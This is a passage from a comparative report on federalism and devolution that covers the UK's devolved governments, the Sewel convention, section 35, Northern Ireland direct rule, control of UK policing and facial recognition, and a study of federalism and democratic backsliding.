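Starting in one Land allowed the courts to step in early. Opponents of Hesse's and Hamburg's laws won a ruling that bound every legislature in Germany before the federal forces had a comparable system. But each Land can now test the limits with its own wording, and opponents may have to challenge the new laws one at a time.

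Separate systems also prevent a chancellor from searching every German police database from one office. Hesse's officers could ask for another Land's data, but that Land's police had to supply it, whereas India's state police routinely copy their records to a national data centre. If more Länder use the same software, connecting their systems will be technically easier but would still need a legal basis. Searching the internet for faces would not depend on any Land's records.

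The party that wins a Land's elections controls its police software, and in Saxony-Anhalt that could soon be the AfD. The police act limits how a minister may use the software, but the Land's parliament can change the act.

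## United Kingdom: devolved governments under a sovereign Parliament

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have no equivalent of Germany's eternity clause, and the UK Parliament could abolish their governments by an ordinary act. It abolished the Northern Ireland Parliament this way in 1973 and the Greater London Council in 1986. Since 1999 UK governments have used milder measures, such as passing laws on devolved subjects without the devolved legislatures' consent, blocking a Scottish bill and suspending the Northern Ireland Assembly.

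### What the devolution acts transfer

Tony Blair's Labour government passed the three main devolution acts in 1998, each after a referendum. The Scotland Act lists the subjects that the UK Parliament keeps, including defence, foreign affairs, immigration and the constitution. The Scottish Parliament can make laws on everything else. Wales has worked on the same principle since 2018, with a longer list.

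| | Scotland | Wales | Northern Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, schools, local government | Devolved | Devolved | Devolved |
| Police and criminal justice | Devolved | Kept by London | Devolved since 2010 |
| Income tax | Sets rates and bands on earnings | Sets part of each rate | Kept by London |
| Forming a government | Parliament elects a first minister | Parliament elects a first minister | Unionists and nationalists must share power |
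| Vote on leaving the UK | Needs London's agreement | Needs London's agreement | London must call one if a majority for Irish unity seems likely |

Each devolved government has its own ministers, budget and officials. Officials in Scotland and Wales belong to the UK civil service but answer to the devolved ministers. Most of the money comes from the UK government as a block grant. The Treasury calculates the annual change in the grant with the Barnett formula, which no act of Parliament requires it to use.

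Section 28 of the *Scotland Act 1998* gives the Scottish Parliament its power to make laws. Subsection 7 preserves the UK Parliament's power to legislate for Scotland. Both parliaments can therefore legislate on Scottish schools, and the UK Parliament can change or repeal the Scottish Parliament's laws. The Welsh and Northern Irish acts contain similar provisions.

### The Sewel convention and the Miller ruling

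In 1998 the government wanted to reassure the new legislatures without limiting Parliament's legal power. Lord Sewel, a Scottish Office minister, told the House of Lords that he expected a convention to develop under which Parliament would not normally legislate on devolved matters without the devolved legislature's consent. Sceptical Scot's *Conventional wisdom* (2017) explains that a legal ban would have made no sense in a system where Parliament can make or unmake any law.

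A constitutional convention is a rule that politicians follow although no court enforces it. Under this one, ministers in London ask the devolved legislature to pass a consent motion. This mostly worked between 1999 and 2019. According to Allen and Paun, in *Labour should commit to both the letter and the spirit*, the three legislatures consented to more than 200 acts in that period and refused nine times. Changes to the bills settled most of those disputes.

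After the Scottish independence referendum of 2014, Parliament wrote the convention into the Scotland Act as section 28(8), which took effect in 2016. The subsection begins "But it is recognised that" and keeps the word "normally". Parliament did the same for Wales a year later.

In January 2017, the Supreme Court considered what this wording meant. Gina Miller, an investment manager, had challenged the government's plan to start leaving the European Union without an act of Parliament, and she won by eight judges to three. The Scottish and Welsh governments also argued that the convention applied to any such act. All eleven judges declined to rule on that point, holding that Parliament had only acknowledged a political convention and would have chosen different words if it had wanted courts to enforce the rule. *Constitutional conventions of the United Kingdom* quotes the judgment's statement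 that judges are "neither the parents nor the guardians of political conventions".

The ruling gave section 28(8) almost no legal effect. The court could have stated what the convention required without enforcing it, as the Supreme Court of Canada did in 1981. The Canadian court found that the federal government could legally ask London to change the constitution without the provinces' agreement, but that a convention required substantial provincial consent. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau then went back to negotiate with the provinces. The UK court made no such finding for the Scottish and Welsh governments to use in argument.

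### Laws passed without consent

Brexit ended the period of easy agreement. Between 2019 and 2024 Parliament passed 50 acts for which ministers had sought the Scottish Parliament's consent, and nine of them became law without it. For Wales, 12 of 49 such acts became law without consent, according to the Ministry of Housing, Communities & Local Government's *Written Evidence (GOU0012)*. For Northern Ireland, 32 of 54 did, but the devolved institutions there were not working when 22 of the 32 passed.

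The devolved governments count more cases than the UK government does. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *The Governance of the Union* compares the two sides' lists. The Scottish government lists 12 acts since 2018 and the UK government lists 10. For Wales, the committee's list has 23 acts since 2013 and the UK government's has 12. The two sides often disagree about whether a bill concerns devolved matters, and no independent body settles the question. Allen and Paun observe that any subject the UK government declares to be its own is treated as such.

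The main acts on the UK government's list are these.

| Act | What it did | Legislatures that had not consented |
|---|---|---|
| EU (Withdrawal) Act 2018 | Kept EU law in force and divided the returning powers | Scotland; Northern Ireland's was not sitting |
| EU (Withdrawal Agreement) Act 2020 | Put the exit terms into law | All three |
| EU (Future Relationship) Act 2020 | Put the trade deal with the EU into law | All three |
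| UK Internal Market Act 2020 | Set rules for trade within the UK | All three |
| Subsidy Control Act 2022 | Set UK-wide limits on subsidies | Scotland, Wales |
| Procurement Act 2023 | Changed the rules for public contracts | Scotland, Wales |
| Retained EU Law Act 2023 | Let ministers replace laws inherited from the EU | Scotland, Wales |
| Northern Ireland Troubles Act 2023 | Restricted prosecutions for killings during the conflict | Scotland; Northern Ireland's was not sitting |

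**The EU (Withdrawal) Act 2018.** Many of the powers returning from Brussels, such as those over farming, fishing and the environment, covered devolved subjects. The first draft of the bill kept all of them in London until ministers chose to release them. After protests, the government changed the bill so that the powers would go to the devolved legislatures unless UK ministers froze them, which they could do for up to five years. Ministers had to ask the legislature for consent to each freeze but could go ahead even if it refused.

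The Welsh government accepted this compromise. The Scottish Parliament rejected it in May 2018 by 93 votes to 30, with only the Conservatives supporting it. The next month, the House of Commons debated the devolution changes for less than twenty minutes, and the bill became law. Ministers never used the freezing power before it lapsed in 2022, so the Scottish Parliament lost little in practice.

The Scottish Parliament had also passed its own bill to keep EU law in force in devolved areas. One section required UK ministers to get the Scottish ministers' consent before certain regulations could take effect. The UK government's law officers referred the bill to the UK Supreme Court. Before the court ruled, the UK Parliament passed the 2018 act and added it to the list of laws that the Scottish Parliament may not modify. In December 2018 the court found that most of the Scottish bill had been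 lawful when the Scottish Parliament passed it, but that the 2018 act had since made parts of it unlawful.

The judges held that the consent section had been unlawful from the start because it conflicted with section 28(7). They reasoned that the consent section made the effect of UK laws "conditional on the consent of the Scottish Ministers" (quoted in Jamieson, 2024, *Altering the Effect of Section 28(7) of the Scotland Act 1998*). The Scottish Parliament therefore cannot give itself the veto that the Sewel convention seems to provide.

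Under the UK Internal Market Act 2020, goods that a business can lawfully sell in one part of the UK can generally be sold in the others. Scotland can still set standards for goods made in Scotland, but it usually cannot keep out English goods that fall below them. The UK government argued that firms needed protection from four different sets of rules. Allen and Paun report that the government passed the bill even though it accepted that every section related to devolved matters.

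Scotland's deposit return scheme shows how the act works. Shoppers would pay a deposit on drinks containers and get it back when they returned them. Unless the scheme was excluded from the act, sellers could bring in drinks from England that carried no deposit. *Intergovernmental activity update Q1 and Q2 2026* (Bosse, 2026) reports that in 2023 the UK government offered a temporary exclusion that did not cover glass bottles, and the Scottish government put off its scheme. Scotland now plans to join a UK-wide launch in October 2027, still without glass. The Welsh government withdrew from the joint plan, insisted on including glass, and won an exclusion for it in February 2026. UK ministers have the power to grant exclusions, so a devolved policy can depend on who holds office in London.

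UK ministers still change some bills when devolved governments refuse consent. The Scottish and Welsh governments first opposed the Health and Care Act 2022, then supported it after ministers agreed to consult them on medicines data and give them extra powers. When the Scottish government opposed an immigration bill, ministers removed the Scottish provisions.

### The Scottish gender recognition bill

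On 22 December 2022 the Scottish Parliament voted by 86 to 39 to make it easier for people to change their legal sex. Under the UK's existing law, an applicant needs a medical diagnosis of gender dysphoria, must be at least 18 and must have lived in the acquired gender for two years. The Scottish bill removed the need for a diagnosis, lowered the age to 16 and cut the period to three months, or six for applicants under 18.

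A bill becomes law when the monarch gives royal assent. Section 35 of the Scotland Act lets the Scottish Secretary, a UK minister, forbid the Scottish Parliament's presiding officer to submit a bill for assent. One ground is that the bill changes the law as it applies to reserved matters in a way that the minister has reasonable grounds to believe would harm how that law works. The minister must act within four weeks and give reasons. Alister Jack was the first to use the power, on 17 January 2023.

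Jack's reasons concerned the Equality Act 2010, which covers all of Great Britain and is a reserved matter. He argued that different rules for legal sex in Scotland and England would cause confusion, that easier applications might attract fraud, and that the bill would affect single-sex clubs, schools and equal pay. Gallop records in *Constitutional conventions* that Scottish ministers complained London had made "no representations throughout the 9-month passage of the bill".

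The section 35 order is separate from the Sewel Convention, although The Politics Teacher's *The Sewel Convention*, a teaching page, presents it as a last resort under that convention. The convention concerns the UK Parliament's laws, while section 35, which has full legal force, concerns the Scottish Parliament's laws.

The Scottish government asked the Court of Session in Edinburgh to cancel the order. Its lawyers argued that the bill left the Equality Act unchanged, that Jack had acted on a disagreement over policy, and that his interpretation would let a minister veto almost any bill he disliked. They also relied on an agreement between the governments that such powers were a last resort.

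Lady Haldane ruled for Jack on 8 December 2023. She held that the bill changed the law as it applied to a reserved matter, because the Equality Act treated people according to their legal sex and the bill changed who could alter theirs. The agreement between the governments was a political statement and did not legally bind Jack. She found that he had considered relevant material and reached a view that a rational minister could hold, but did not decide whether he was right. She rejected the claim that the order undermined devolution, because section 35 was part of the devolution settlement.

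The Scottish government announced later that month that it would not appeal, and the bill has never become law. In a different case in April 2025, the Supreme Court rejected one of the judge's premises when it held that "sex" in the Equality Act means biological sex, which a certificate does not change. That ruling would not undermine Jack's argument about conflicting systems, but it would make much of his argument about clubs and schools harder to make today.

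Section 35 gives a UK minister a power that the German federal government lacks, since no federal minister can stop a Land's bill from becoming law. India's governors can hold up state bills for longer and need not give a court any reasons. The section 35 order also carried fairly little political risk, because polls had found that most Scots opposed the bill's main changes.

### Direct rule in Northern Ireland

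Northern Ireland had its own parliament, known as Stormont, from 1921. The act that created it contained a clause like section 28(7), but by convention London left Stormont's affairs alone for almost fifty years. Unionists, who want to stay in the UK and are mostly Protestant, won every election. Catholics faced discrimination in housing, public jobs and local voting. Violence followed the civil rights protests of the late 1960s, and the army arrived in 1969.

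On 30 January 1972, soldiers shot dead 13 people at a march in Derry. Edward Heath's government then told Northern Ireland's prime minister, Brian Faulkner, that it would take over responsibility for law and order. Faulkner's cabinet refused to stay in office without that responsibility. On 24 March Heath announced direct rule, and within a week Parliament passed an act suspending Stormont and giving its ministers' powers to a Secretary of State. Unionists held a two-day strike, and about 100,000 people gathered outside the parliament building. The protests did not stop the transfer, and the civil service carried on under its new minister, as Prussia's had in 1932. Parliament abolished Stormont in 1973.

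Two years after Stormont's ministers had failed to obstruct London, local workers succeeded. In January 1974 an executive shared between unionists and nationalists took office with London's support. Loyalists opposed to power-sharing called a general strike in May and cut the electricity supply. The army had thousands of soldiers in Northern Ireland but too few people who could run the power stations, and the executive collapsed after two weeks. The strikers held no office, yet they brought down a regional government that London wanted to keep.

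Direct rule then lasted until December 1999. Unlike President's Rule in India, it had no three-year limit, because Parliament could keep renewing it.

The Northern Ireland Act 1998, passed after the Good Friday Agreement, created an assembly in which unionists and nationalists must govern together. When the Irish Republican Army failed to disarm on time, Parliament passed another act in February 2000 allowing the Secretary of State to suspend the assembly. Ministers suspended it for more than three months that year, twice for a single day in 2001, and from October 2002 until May 2007. The Irish government objected that the agreement between the two countries contained no such power. Parliament repealed the 2000 act as part of the deal that restored the assembly in 2007.

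The later breakdowns began in Belfast. Either of the two main parties can bring down the executive by withdrawing, as Sinn Féin did from 2017 to 2020 and the Democratic Unionists did from 2022 to 2024. London did not bring back full direct rule, and civil servants ran the departments without ministers. In 2018 the courts cancelled their approval of a waste incinerator because such a decision needed a minister. Parliament then passed an act giving officials more freedom to make decisions. Parliament also legalised same-sex marriage and changed the abortion law in Northern Ireland when no assembly was sitting that could refuse.

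### The abolition of the Greater London Council

The Greater London Council, a local authority that could not make laws, ran transport, planning and other services across the capital from 1965. Labour won control of the council in 1981, and the next day its councillors replaced their leader with Ken Livingstone. He cut transport fares, but the courts ruled the subsidy for the cut unlawful. He displayed London's unemployment figures on the roof of County Hall, across the river from Parliament.

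Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives promised in their 1983 manifesto to abolish the Greater London Council and six similar authorities in other English cities, all controlled by Labour. They called the councils a wasteful extra layer of government. Opponents saw the plan as an attack on elected rivals.

The government first tried to cancel the 1985 Greater London Council election and hand the council to members nominated by London's boroughs, which would have given the Conservatives control for its last year. The House of Lords defeated this plan in 1984, so the existing councillors stayed on. Polls found that roughly three-quarters of Londoners opposed abolition. Parliament still abolished the council, and its powers passed to the boroughs, joint boards and central government on 1 April 1986.

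The Conservatives won slightly more London seats in 1987 than they had in 1983. Londoners went without an elected city government for 14 years, until a Labour government restored one after a referendum. Livingstone won the first election for mayor in 2000.

### How well politics protects devolution

Defenders of the present system argue that no government would now dare to abolish the Scottish Parliament, whatever the law allows. Voters approved it in 1997 by 74% to 26%. In Northern Ireland, 71% voted for the Good Friday Agreement. Wales approved its assembly by less than one percentage point in 1997, but in 2011 almost two-thirds voted to give it full power to make laws. Stormont, created in 1921, and the Greater London Council were both set up without a referendum, so abolishing them did not overturn a referendum result.

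Since 2016 the Scotland Act has declared the Scottish Parliament permanent and ruled out abolition unless Scots vote for it in a referendum. Wales has a similar clause. A later Parliament could repeal either clause, and after *Miller* judges probably would not stop it.

Ignoring Scottish opinion has sometimes hurt governments. In March 1979 James Callaghan's Labour government fell by a single vote after the Scottish National Party (SNP) turned against it for failing to set up the assembly that a narrow majority of Scottish voters had supported. The Conservatives opposed devolution for the next 18 years and lost all their Scottish seats in 1997, though the loss of industrial jobs and an unpopular local tax also contributed.

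Governments have faced a much smaller penalty for overriding individual powers. In December 2019 Boris Johnson lost more than half of the Conservatives' 13 Scottish seats and still won a majority of 80, because England elects more than four-fifths of the House of Commons. His government then passed four of the eight acts in the table above. A prime minister who does not need Scottish or Welsh votes can disregard the Sewel convention without much risk, and the UK has no chamber like the Bundesrat where devolved governments could stop him. The public vote that protects the Scottish Parliament's existence does not protect its individual powers in the same way, and few voters follow disputes over subsidy rules.

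### Since the elections of May 2026

On 7 May 2026 the SNP won its fifth Scottish election in a row, with 58 of 129 seats, according to the Institute for Government's *Scottish elections 2026*. Labour and Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, won 17 each. In Wales the nationalist party Plaid Cymru won 43 of 96 seats and Reform 34. Labour, which had led every Welsh government since 1999, won only nine (Vote Wales, 2026). Keir Starmer resigned as prime minister after these results, and Andy Burnham replaced him. Sinn Féin already held the first minister's post in Northern Ireland, so nationalists now lead all three devolved governments.

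The Scottish Parliament voted 72 to 55 to ask London for a section 30 order, which would let it hold an independence referendum, according to Mediafax's *Guvernul Scoției vrea un nou referendum pentru desprinderea de Regatul Unit*. It cannot hold one by itself, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the question is reserved to Westminster. Burnham refused the request. John Swinney's government published a draft referendum bill in August but will not introduce it until it has the power to hold a referendum.

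In September an SNP member asked Burnham why Northern Ireland has a legal route to a vote and Scotland has none. Burnham described when a vote on Irish unity could take place and said it was "exactly the same situation in Scotland". Swinney quoted this in a letter the same day, *FM writes to PM on Scotland's right to decide* (Scottish Government, 2026), and asked for it to be put into law. Burnham backed away from the comparison, and his spokesman later called a referendum "off limits". McWilliam (2026), in *When IndyRef2 is a question of law*, argues that a right is not dependable if it rests on the wording of individual prime ministers.

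Swinney's position is weaker than the vote in the Scottish Parliament suggests. The American Conservative's *Burnham Inadvertently Reinvigorates Scottish Separatism* cites a YouGov poll in which fewer than 20% of Scots called a referendum a priority.

The Welsh first minister, Rhun ap Iorwerth, asked for control of policing and justice, railways, welfare and the Crown Estate, which owns much of the seabed used for offshore wind. Burnham had promised a "fair hearing", but on 20 November he rejected every request except the one on welfare, which his letter does not seem to have covered. According to Mansfield's *First Minister calls for ‘new alliance’ to press for more powers*, Burnham argued that a shared police system helps forces work across the border and gives Welsh officers specialist support, and he offered talks on a stronger Welsh role within the existing law. Ap Iorwerth is trying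 to build an alliance for more devolution, but he has ruled out an independence vote before 2030.

These disputes concern powers that London will not give up. Burnham has not tried to take back any devolved powers, and he told Swinney that he would not bypass the Scottish Parliament. The Sewel convention has worked for at least one major bill, the nationalisation of the steel industry, to which the Scottish Parliament consented in June. Labour promised in 2024 to strengthen the convention through a new agreement with the devolved governments. This was on the agenda for a joint meeting in February 2026, but ministers ran out of time to discuss it.

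The SNP hopes that no party will win a majority at the next general election. Seamus Logan, an SNP MP, said the party would keep Burnham in office in return for a referendum, according to London Loves Business' *SNP warns Burnham his ‘democratic credentials will collapse’ over EU referendum stance*. Regional parties in India gained that kind of influence when national governments needed their votes. Scotland elects 57 of the 650 MPs, so the SNP's bargaining power would depend on a close result in England.

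## United Kingdom: who controls the police and their AI

Burnham refused in November 2026 to devolve policing to Wales, so the UK still has three systems. Scotland and Northern Ireland oversee their own police. Wales's four local forces work under the same laws and the same UK minister, the Home Secretary, as the 39 in England.

### Who appoints, pays and gives orders

| | Scotland | Northern Ireland | England and Wales |
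|---|---|---|---|
| Forces | One, Police Scotland | One, the Police Service of Northern Ireland | 43 |
| Who appoints and can remove the chief | Scottish Police Authority, with Scottish ministers' approval | Policing Board, with the Northern Ireland justice department's approval | An elected police and crime commissioner or mayor in most areas; the Home Secretary has the main say in London |
| Who pays | Scottish government | Northern Ireland's justice department, plus UK money for security | Home Office and council tax payers; in Wales, also the Welsh government |
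| When London can give orders | Not in everyday policing | Not in everyday policing | To make a failing force improve, or to make forces lend each other officers |

In all three of the UK's police systems, the police chief decides whom to investigate and arrest. Scottish ministers appoint the members of the Scottish Police Authority and can give it directions, but not about a specific operation. Ten Assembly members and nine independents sit on Northern Ireland's Policing Board, so unionists and nationalists oversee the force together.

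The UK government keeps responsibility for national security throughout the UK, but it cannot order Scottish officers to clear a street. In May 2021, Home Office immigration officers detained two men in Kenmure Street, Glasgow, and hundreds of residents surrounded the van. The UK government controls immigration, but Police Scotland was responsible for dealing with the crowd. After about eight hours, its commander released the men, citing public safety.

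The National Crime Agency (NCA), which investigates organised crime across the UK, started work in 2013. Nationalist parties in Northern Ireland refused to let it use full police powers there because it would not be accountable to the Policing Board. It got those powers in 2015, after the UK government agreed that it would report to the board and need the chief constable's consent to use them.

The Home Secretary has more influence in England and Wales but cannot dismiss most chief constables. In 2025 West Midlands Police advised barring fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in Birmingham, partly on the basis of an earlier match that never took place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, later admitted that the error came from Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. In January 2026 the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told Parliament that she had lost confidence in him but had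 no power to remove him. A critical inspectors' report supported her position, and he retired two days after her statement.

Local overseers have little say over police equipment supplied by central government. In 1987 the Court of Appeal held that the Home Secretary could supply plastic bullets and tear gas to a chief constable without the local police authority's agreement. A Home Secretary might rely on the same reasoning to give a willing chief constable AI tools that local overseers opposed.

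### The plans of 2026 and what has become law

The Home Office's white paper *From local to national* (January 2026) proposed a new policing structure for England and Wales. A National Police Service would absorb the National Crime Agency, counter-terrorism policing and the College of Policing, which sets professional standards. It would buy equipment for every force and set mandatory standards for technology and data. There would be far fewer local forces.

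Elected police and crime commissioners would be abolished in May 2028. Mayors would take over their role where possible, and elsewhere boards of council leaders would appoint and dismiss chief constables. The Home Secretary would regain the power to dismiss a chief constable.

The white paper also promised £115 million over three years for a national centre for AI in policing, known as Police.AI. The centre would test AI tools, help forces adopt them, and publish a register of the tools that forces use.

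Mahmood told the House of Commons that the new service would cover the whole UK, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police Reform White Paper Debate* (2026). It would have full operational powers in England and Wales and a different remit in Scotland and Northern Ireland.

As of early December 2026, Parliament has not enacted the new structure, so the 43 forces and their elected commissioners remain in place. The UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), dated 29 April, is a separate law covering matters such as public order and police powers. In September Mahmood said that officials were still drafting the Police Reform Bill and that the national service would need an act to define its commissioner's powers, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). She now plans to introduce the bill in the spring, according to LBC's *Police forces in England and Wales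 to be restructured into local commands*.

The government can spend money on AI without waiting for the bill. Police.AI already has a director, and ministers have paid £11 million to triple the number of vans with live facial recognition cameras, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). A minister told the House of Lords that the national service would first run shared IT and police aircraft and take on crime-fighting later, according to Westminster Brief's *National Police Service*. Local forces could therefore come to depend on its IT before it investigates any crimes.

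It is less clear who would police large protests. In January Mahmood told MPs that responsibility for national public order would eventually move to the new service. In November the government described about 200 local commands, with specialist services above them and the national service at the top. The Home Office's *Local Police Commands created to tackle everyday crime* (2026) gave public order to the middle layer. The two statements are compatible if regional forces police demonstrations and the national service coordinates them. The bill's wording will matter because a national commissioner who could send officers to a protest would be far more useful to a Home Secretary than one who could only advise.

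### Rules on live facial recognition

No act of Parliament deals specifically with live facial recognition in England and Wales. Police rely on their general powers to prevent crime, within the limits of data protection, human rights and equality law. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, sued South Wales Police over its use of the technology, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour. It found that the force's rules left officers too much choice over whom to look for and where to place the cameras. The force rewrote its rules and resumed using the technology, and the Welsh government had no power to stop it.

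On 4 November 2026 the government promised a specific law on police facial recognition, a binding code of practice and independent tests for bias. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. The law would be part of the Police Reform Bill, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. It would apply to England and Wales, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

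William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police biometrics in England and Wales, supports the plan. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked who would decide whether a particular use was acceptable and whether the watchdog would have enough money. The campaign group Big Brother Watch objects that codes of practice offer little legal protection when police break them, and wants the government to stop expanding the technology until the safeguards exist.

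The police have some evidence that the cameras help. A trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026. The Metropolitan Police also reported 10.5% less crime in the area than a year earlier, though other causes may explain that fall.

Individual forces can still decline to use facial recognition. Biometric Update reports that Merseyside Police have held back from using it because about 300,000 photographs of people they had arrested were overdue for deletion. The force is acting to avoid legal risk rather than to oppose the national government. The white paper treats differences between forces as a problem, and a national service with mandatory technology standards could make it harder for chiefs to refuse.

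Scotland already has a regulator for police biometrics, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, created by an act of 2020. The Scottish Parliament nominates the commissioner and the monarch appoints him. He wrote a code of practice that took effect in 2022 and covers fingerprints, DNA, photographs and similar data. He can demand information from Police Scotland, publish reports and issue a notice requiring the force to comply with the code. If it ignores the notice, he can take the matter to the Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court.

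He cannot ban a technology. In 2020 a Scottish Parliament committee found no justification for Police Scotland to invest in live facial recognition, and the force had not deployed it when it opened a public discussion about it in 2025. Police Scotland does use software to compare photographs of suspects with stored images.

The Scottish commissioner's powers also do not cover UK bodies working in Scotland, such as the British Transport Police, who patrol the railways. The Home Office plans to use live facial recognition for general immigration enforcement, according to Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*. If the plan extended to Scotland, the commissioner could not stop Home Office officers from scanning faces in Glasgow. The cameras could help officers find people, but the officers might still need Police Scotland to deal with a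 hostile crowd, as they did at Kenmure Street.

### The databases that forces share

UK police forces rely on several national systems, most of which the Home Office runs.

| System | What it holds or does | Who runs it | What the devolved forces have of their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police National Computer and its replacement | Convictions, wanted people, vehicles | Home Office | Scotland keeps its own criminal history records |
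| Police National Database | Intelligence and custody photographs from all forces | Home Office | Their original records |
| IDENT1 | Fingerprint searches | Home Office | No full equivalent |
| National DNA Database | DNA profiles | Home Office | Scotland and Northern Ireland keep their own databases and send copies |
| Airwave | Police radio in Great Britain | A private company, under contracts the Home Office manages | Northern Ireland has its own network |

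The UK created the Police National Database after the murder of two girls in Soham, Cambridgeshire, in 2002. Police in Humberside had known of earlier allegations against the killer, but the information did not reach the school that employed him. Sharing records between forces can save lives, and a region that stopped doing so would endanger its own residents and people elsewhere.

### Could Police Scotland work without London's systems?

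Scottish police officers answer to the Scottish chief constable, so the UK government could not withdraw them. They could still patrol, answer emergency calls, question suspects and take cases to Scottish prosecutors, but they could no longer easily check whether a driver from Manchester was wanted in England. Losing the IDENT1 fingerprint database would also slow searches of Scotland's own fingerprints. Losing the Airwave radio network would do the most immediate damage, because officers would have to coordinate by mobile phone. Northern Ireland's police would keep their radios but lose some of the intelligence on paramilitary groups that they get from MI5, the UK's domestic intelligence agency.

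The closest precedent is Brexit. At the end of 2020, UK police lost access to the Schengen Information System, an EU database of wanted people and stolen property that they had searched hundreds of millions of times a year. They switched to Interpol, whose alerts are slower and less complete, and were able to keep working. Losing the domestic systems would be much worse, because far more daily police work depends on them.

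A cut-off would also hurt London, because English police need new information from Scotland. But the Home Office would keep the Scottish records already in its databases, while Scotland would lose access to records from the rest of the UK. India's states face the same imbalance after copying their crime records to Delhi.

The UK government could more realistically apply pressure by charging more for systems, delaying upgrades or reducing funding. When Scotland merged its eight forces in 2013, the Treasury ruled that the new force could not reclaim value added tax, a sales tax that local forces can recover. This cost Police Scotland about £25 million a year until the UK government changed the rule in 2018. The case shows that a tax decision in London can reduce a devolved police budget, although the charge was not a punishment, since the UK government had warned of it before the merger.

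The devolved forces also borrow officers. Police Scotland brought in thousands from the rest of the UK for the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow, and Northern Ireland borrowed about 3,600 for the 2013 G8 summit. Without that help, either force could probably handle ordinary policing but not an event of that size. They can also help each other, as when Police Scotland sent officers to Northern Ireland during riots in August 2024.

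### The case for centralising the police

The government's strongest argument concerns crimes that cross force boundaries. The white paper puts fraud at about 4.1 million incidents in the year to June 2025, or 44% of all crime in the survey it uses. A fraudster can target victims in dozens of areas, and each force may see only a few of them. Agreement on a national measure can involve 86 commissioners and chief constables. About 20,000 phones and other devices await forensic examination.

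The government makes a similar case about terrorism. Mahmood told the Commons that counter-terrorism police and the NCA cooperate well but build similar capabilities separately. Police leaders supported the merger in *National Police Service*, a joint statement by Counter Terrorism Policing, the Metropolitan Police and the National Police Chiefs' Council, arguing that terrorists, hostile states and organised criminals are increasingly connected.

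Small forces can also run out of officers. Mahmood said that an incident at the RAF Fairford air base had required every officer on duty in Gloucestershire, and that disorder in Gosport had drawn in officers from 13 forces.

Savings are a weaker argument. The Home Office expects to save £350 million by ending separate purchasing (*White paper sets out reforms to policing*). That is about 2% of the £18.3 billion that forces were due to receive in 2026–27, and reorganisation has its own costs.

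### The case against it

The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC) supports a national service in principle but warns that the plan would give the Home Secretary and the national commissioner unprecedented power, which it calls "constitutionally alien". Its chair, Spurrell, adds in *It's time for policing to modernise* that the national chief would answer directly to the Home Secretary. The commissioners are defending their own jobs, which the government wants to abolish. But *Policing White Paper* (2026) by JUSTICE, a legal reform charity that welcomes the restructuring, also calls for safeguards against political control.

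The arguments about fraud and terrorism support a stronger national investigator, but not a power for the Home Secretary to dismiss local chiefs. The government justifies that power separately, on the grounds that some forces perform much worse than others. A law could let an independent inspectorate decide when a chief has failed badly enough for a minister to act.

Centralised technology projects have a mixed record too. Scotland's merged force cancelled a £46 million national IT system in 2016, after three years of work. Attempts to modernise the Police National Database failed to meet acceptable standards of time, cost and quality, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026). The committee is now examining whether central buying would work better.

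Scotland's merger also made local differences harder to protect. Police Scotland let specialist officers carry handguns on routine duties across the country, including in the Highlands, where there was little gun crime. It restricted the practice in 2014 after local politicians protested. In 2017 the Scottish Police Authority agreed that the chief constable, Phil Gormley, could return from leave while he faced misconduct allegations, which he denied. It reversed the decision after the justice secretary, Michael Matheson, questioned how it had been made. Matheson said he had only asked proper questions, but because Scotland had a single force, questioning one authority was enough to affect who ran the police in the whole country.

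## The comparative evidence, with Brazil, Venezuela and Pakistan as cases

In India, Germany and the United Kingdom, some regional governments have resisted the centre and others have given way. Three countries are too few to show whether strong regions generally help a democracy survive a leader who tries to dismantle it. In *Federalism and Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective*, Kaufman, Kelemen and Kolcak looked for an answer by comparing democracies around the world between 1974 and 2021.

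### How the study counted backsliding

The researchers used yearly scores from V-Dem, a project that rates political systems. Its electoral democracy index measures how free, fair and competitive elections are on a scale from 0 to 1. The study covers the 105 countries that scored at least 0.5 for eight years in a row. The Forum of Federations, an international body, classifies 18 of them as federations. The other 87 are unitary states, whose constitutions do not protect regional powers in the same way.

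To identify backsliding, the researchers used V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which also covers independent courts and other limits on the executive. They found 21 countries whose score had fallen significantly below its earlier peak and for which at least two other democracy indices also showed a slide towards authoritarian rule.

| | Federations | Unitary states |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies in the study | 18 | 87 |
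| Backslid | 4 (22%) | 17 (20%) |
| Backslid and became autocracies | 2 (50% of backsliders) | 9 (53% of backsliders) |

The four federations were the United States, Brazil, India and Venezuela. The researchers measured severity by how far a country's score fell, and speed by dividing that fall by the number of years it took. On average, democracy fell further and faster in the federations, but neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers also replaced the split between federal and unitary states with an index of how much authority regions have, and again found no significant relationship.

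### How little 18 federations can rule out

A study can find no effect because there is none or because it has too few cases to detect one. Suppose a federal constitution halved the risk of backsliding, from about 20% to 10%. About two of 18 federations would then be expected to backslide, but there would still be about a one in ten chance that four or more would. If a federal constitution instead doubled the risk to 40%, about seven would be expected to backslide, but there would be about a one in eleven chance that four or fewer would. Both probabilities are above the usual one-in-twenty threshold for rejecting an explanation, so neither possibility can be ruled out.

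Kaufman and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. With 17 backsliders among the 87 unitary states, the test could have shown a significantly lower risk in federations only if none of the 18 federations had backslid. If each federation had a 10% risk, about half the unitary rate, the chance that none would backslide is about 15% (0.9^18). A study of this size would therefore miss a halving of the risk about 85% of the time.

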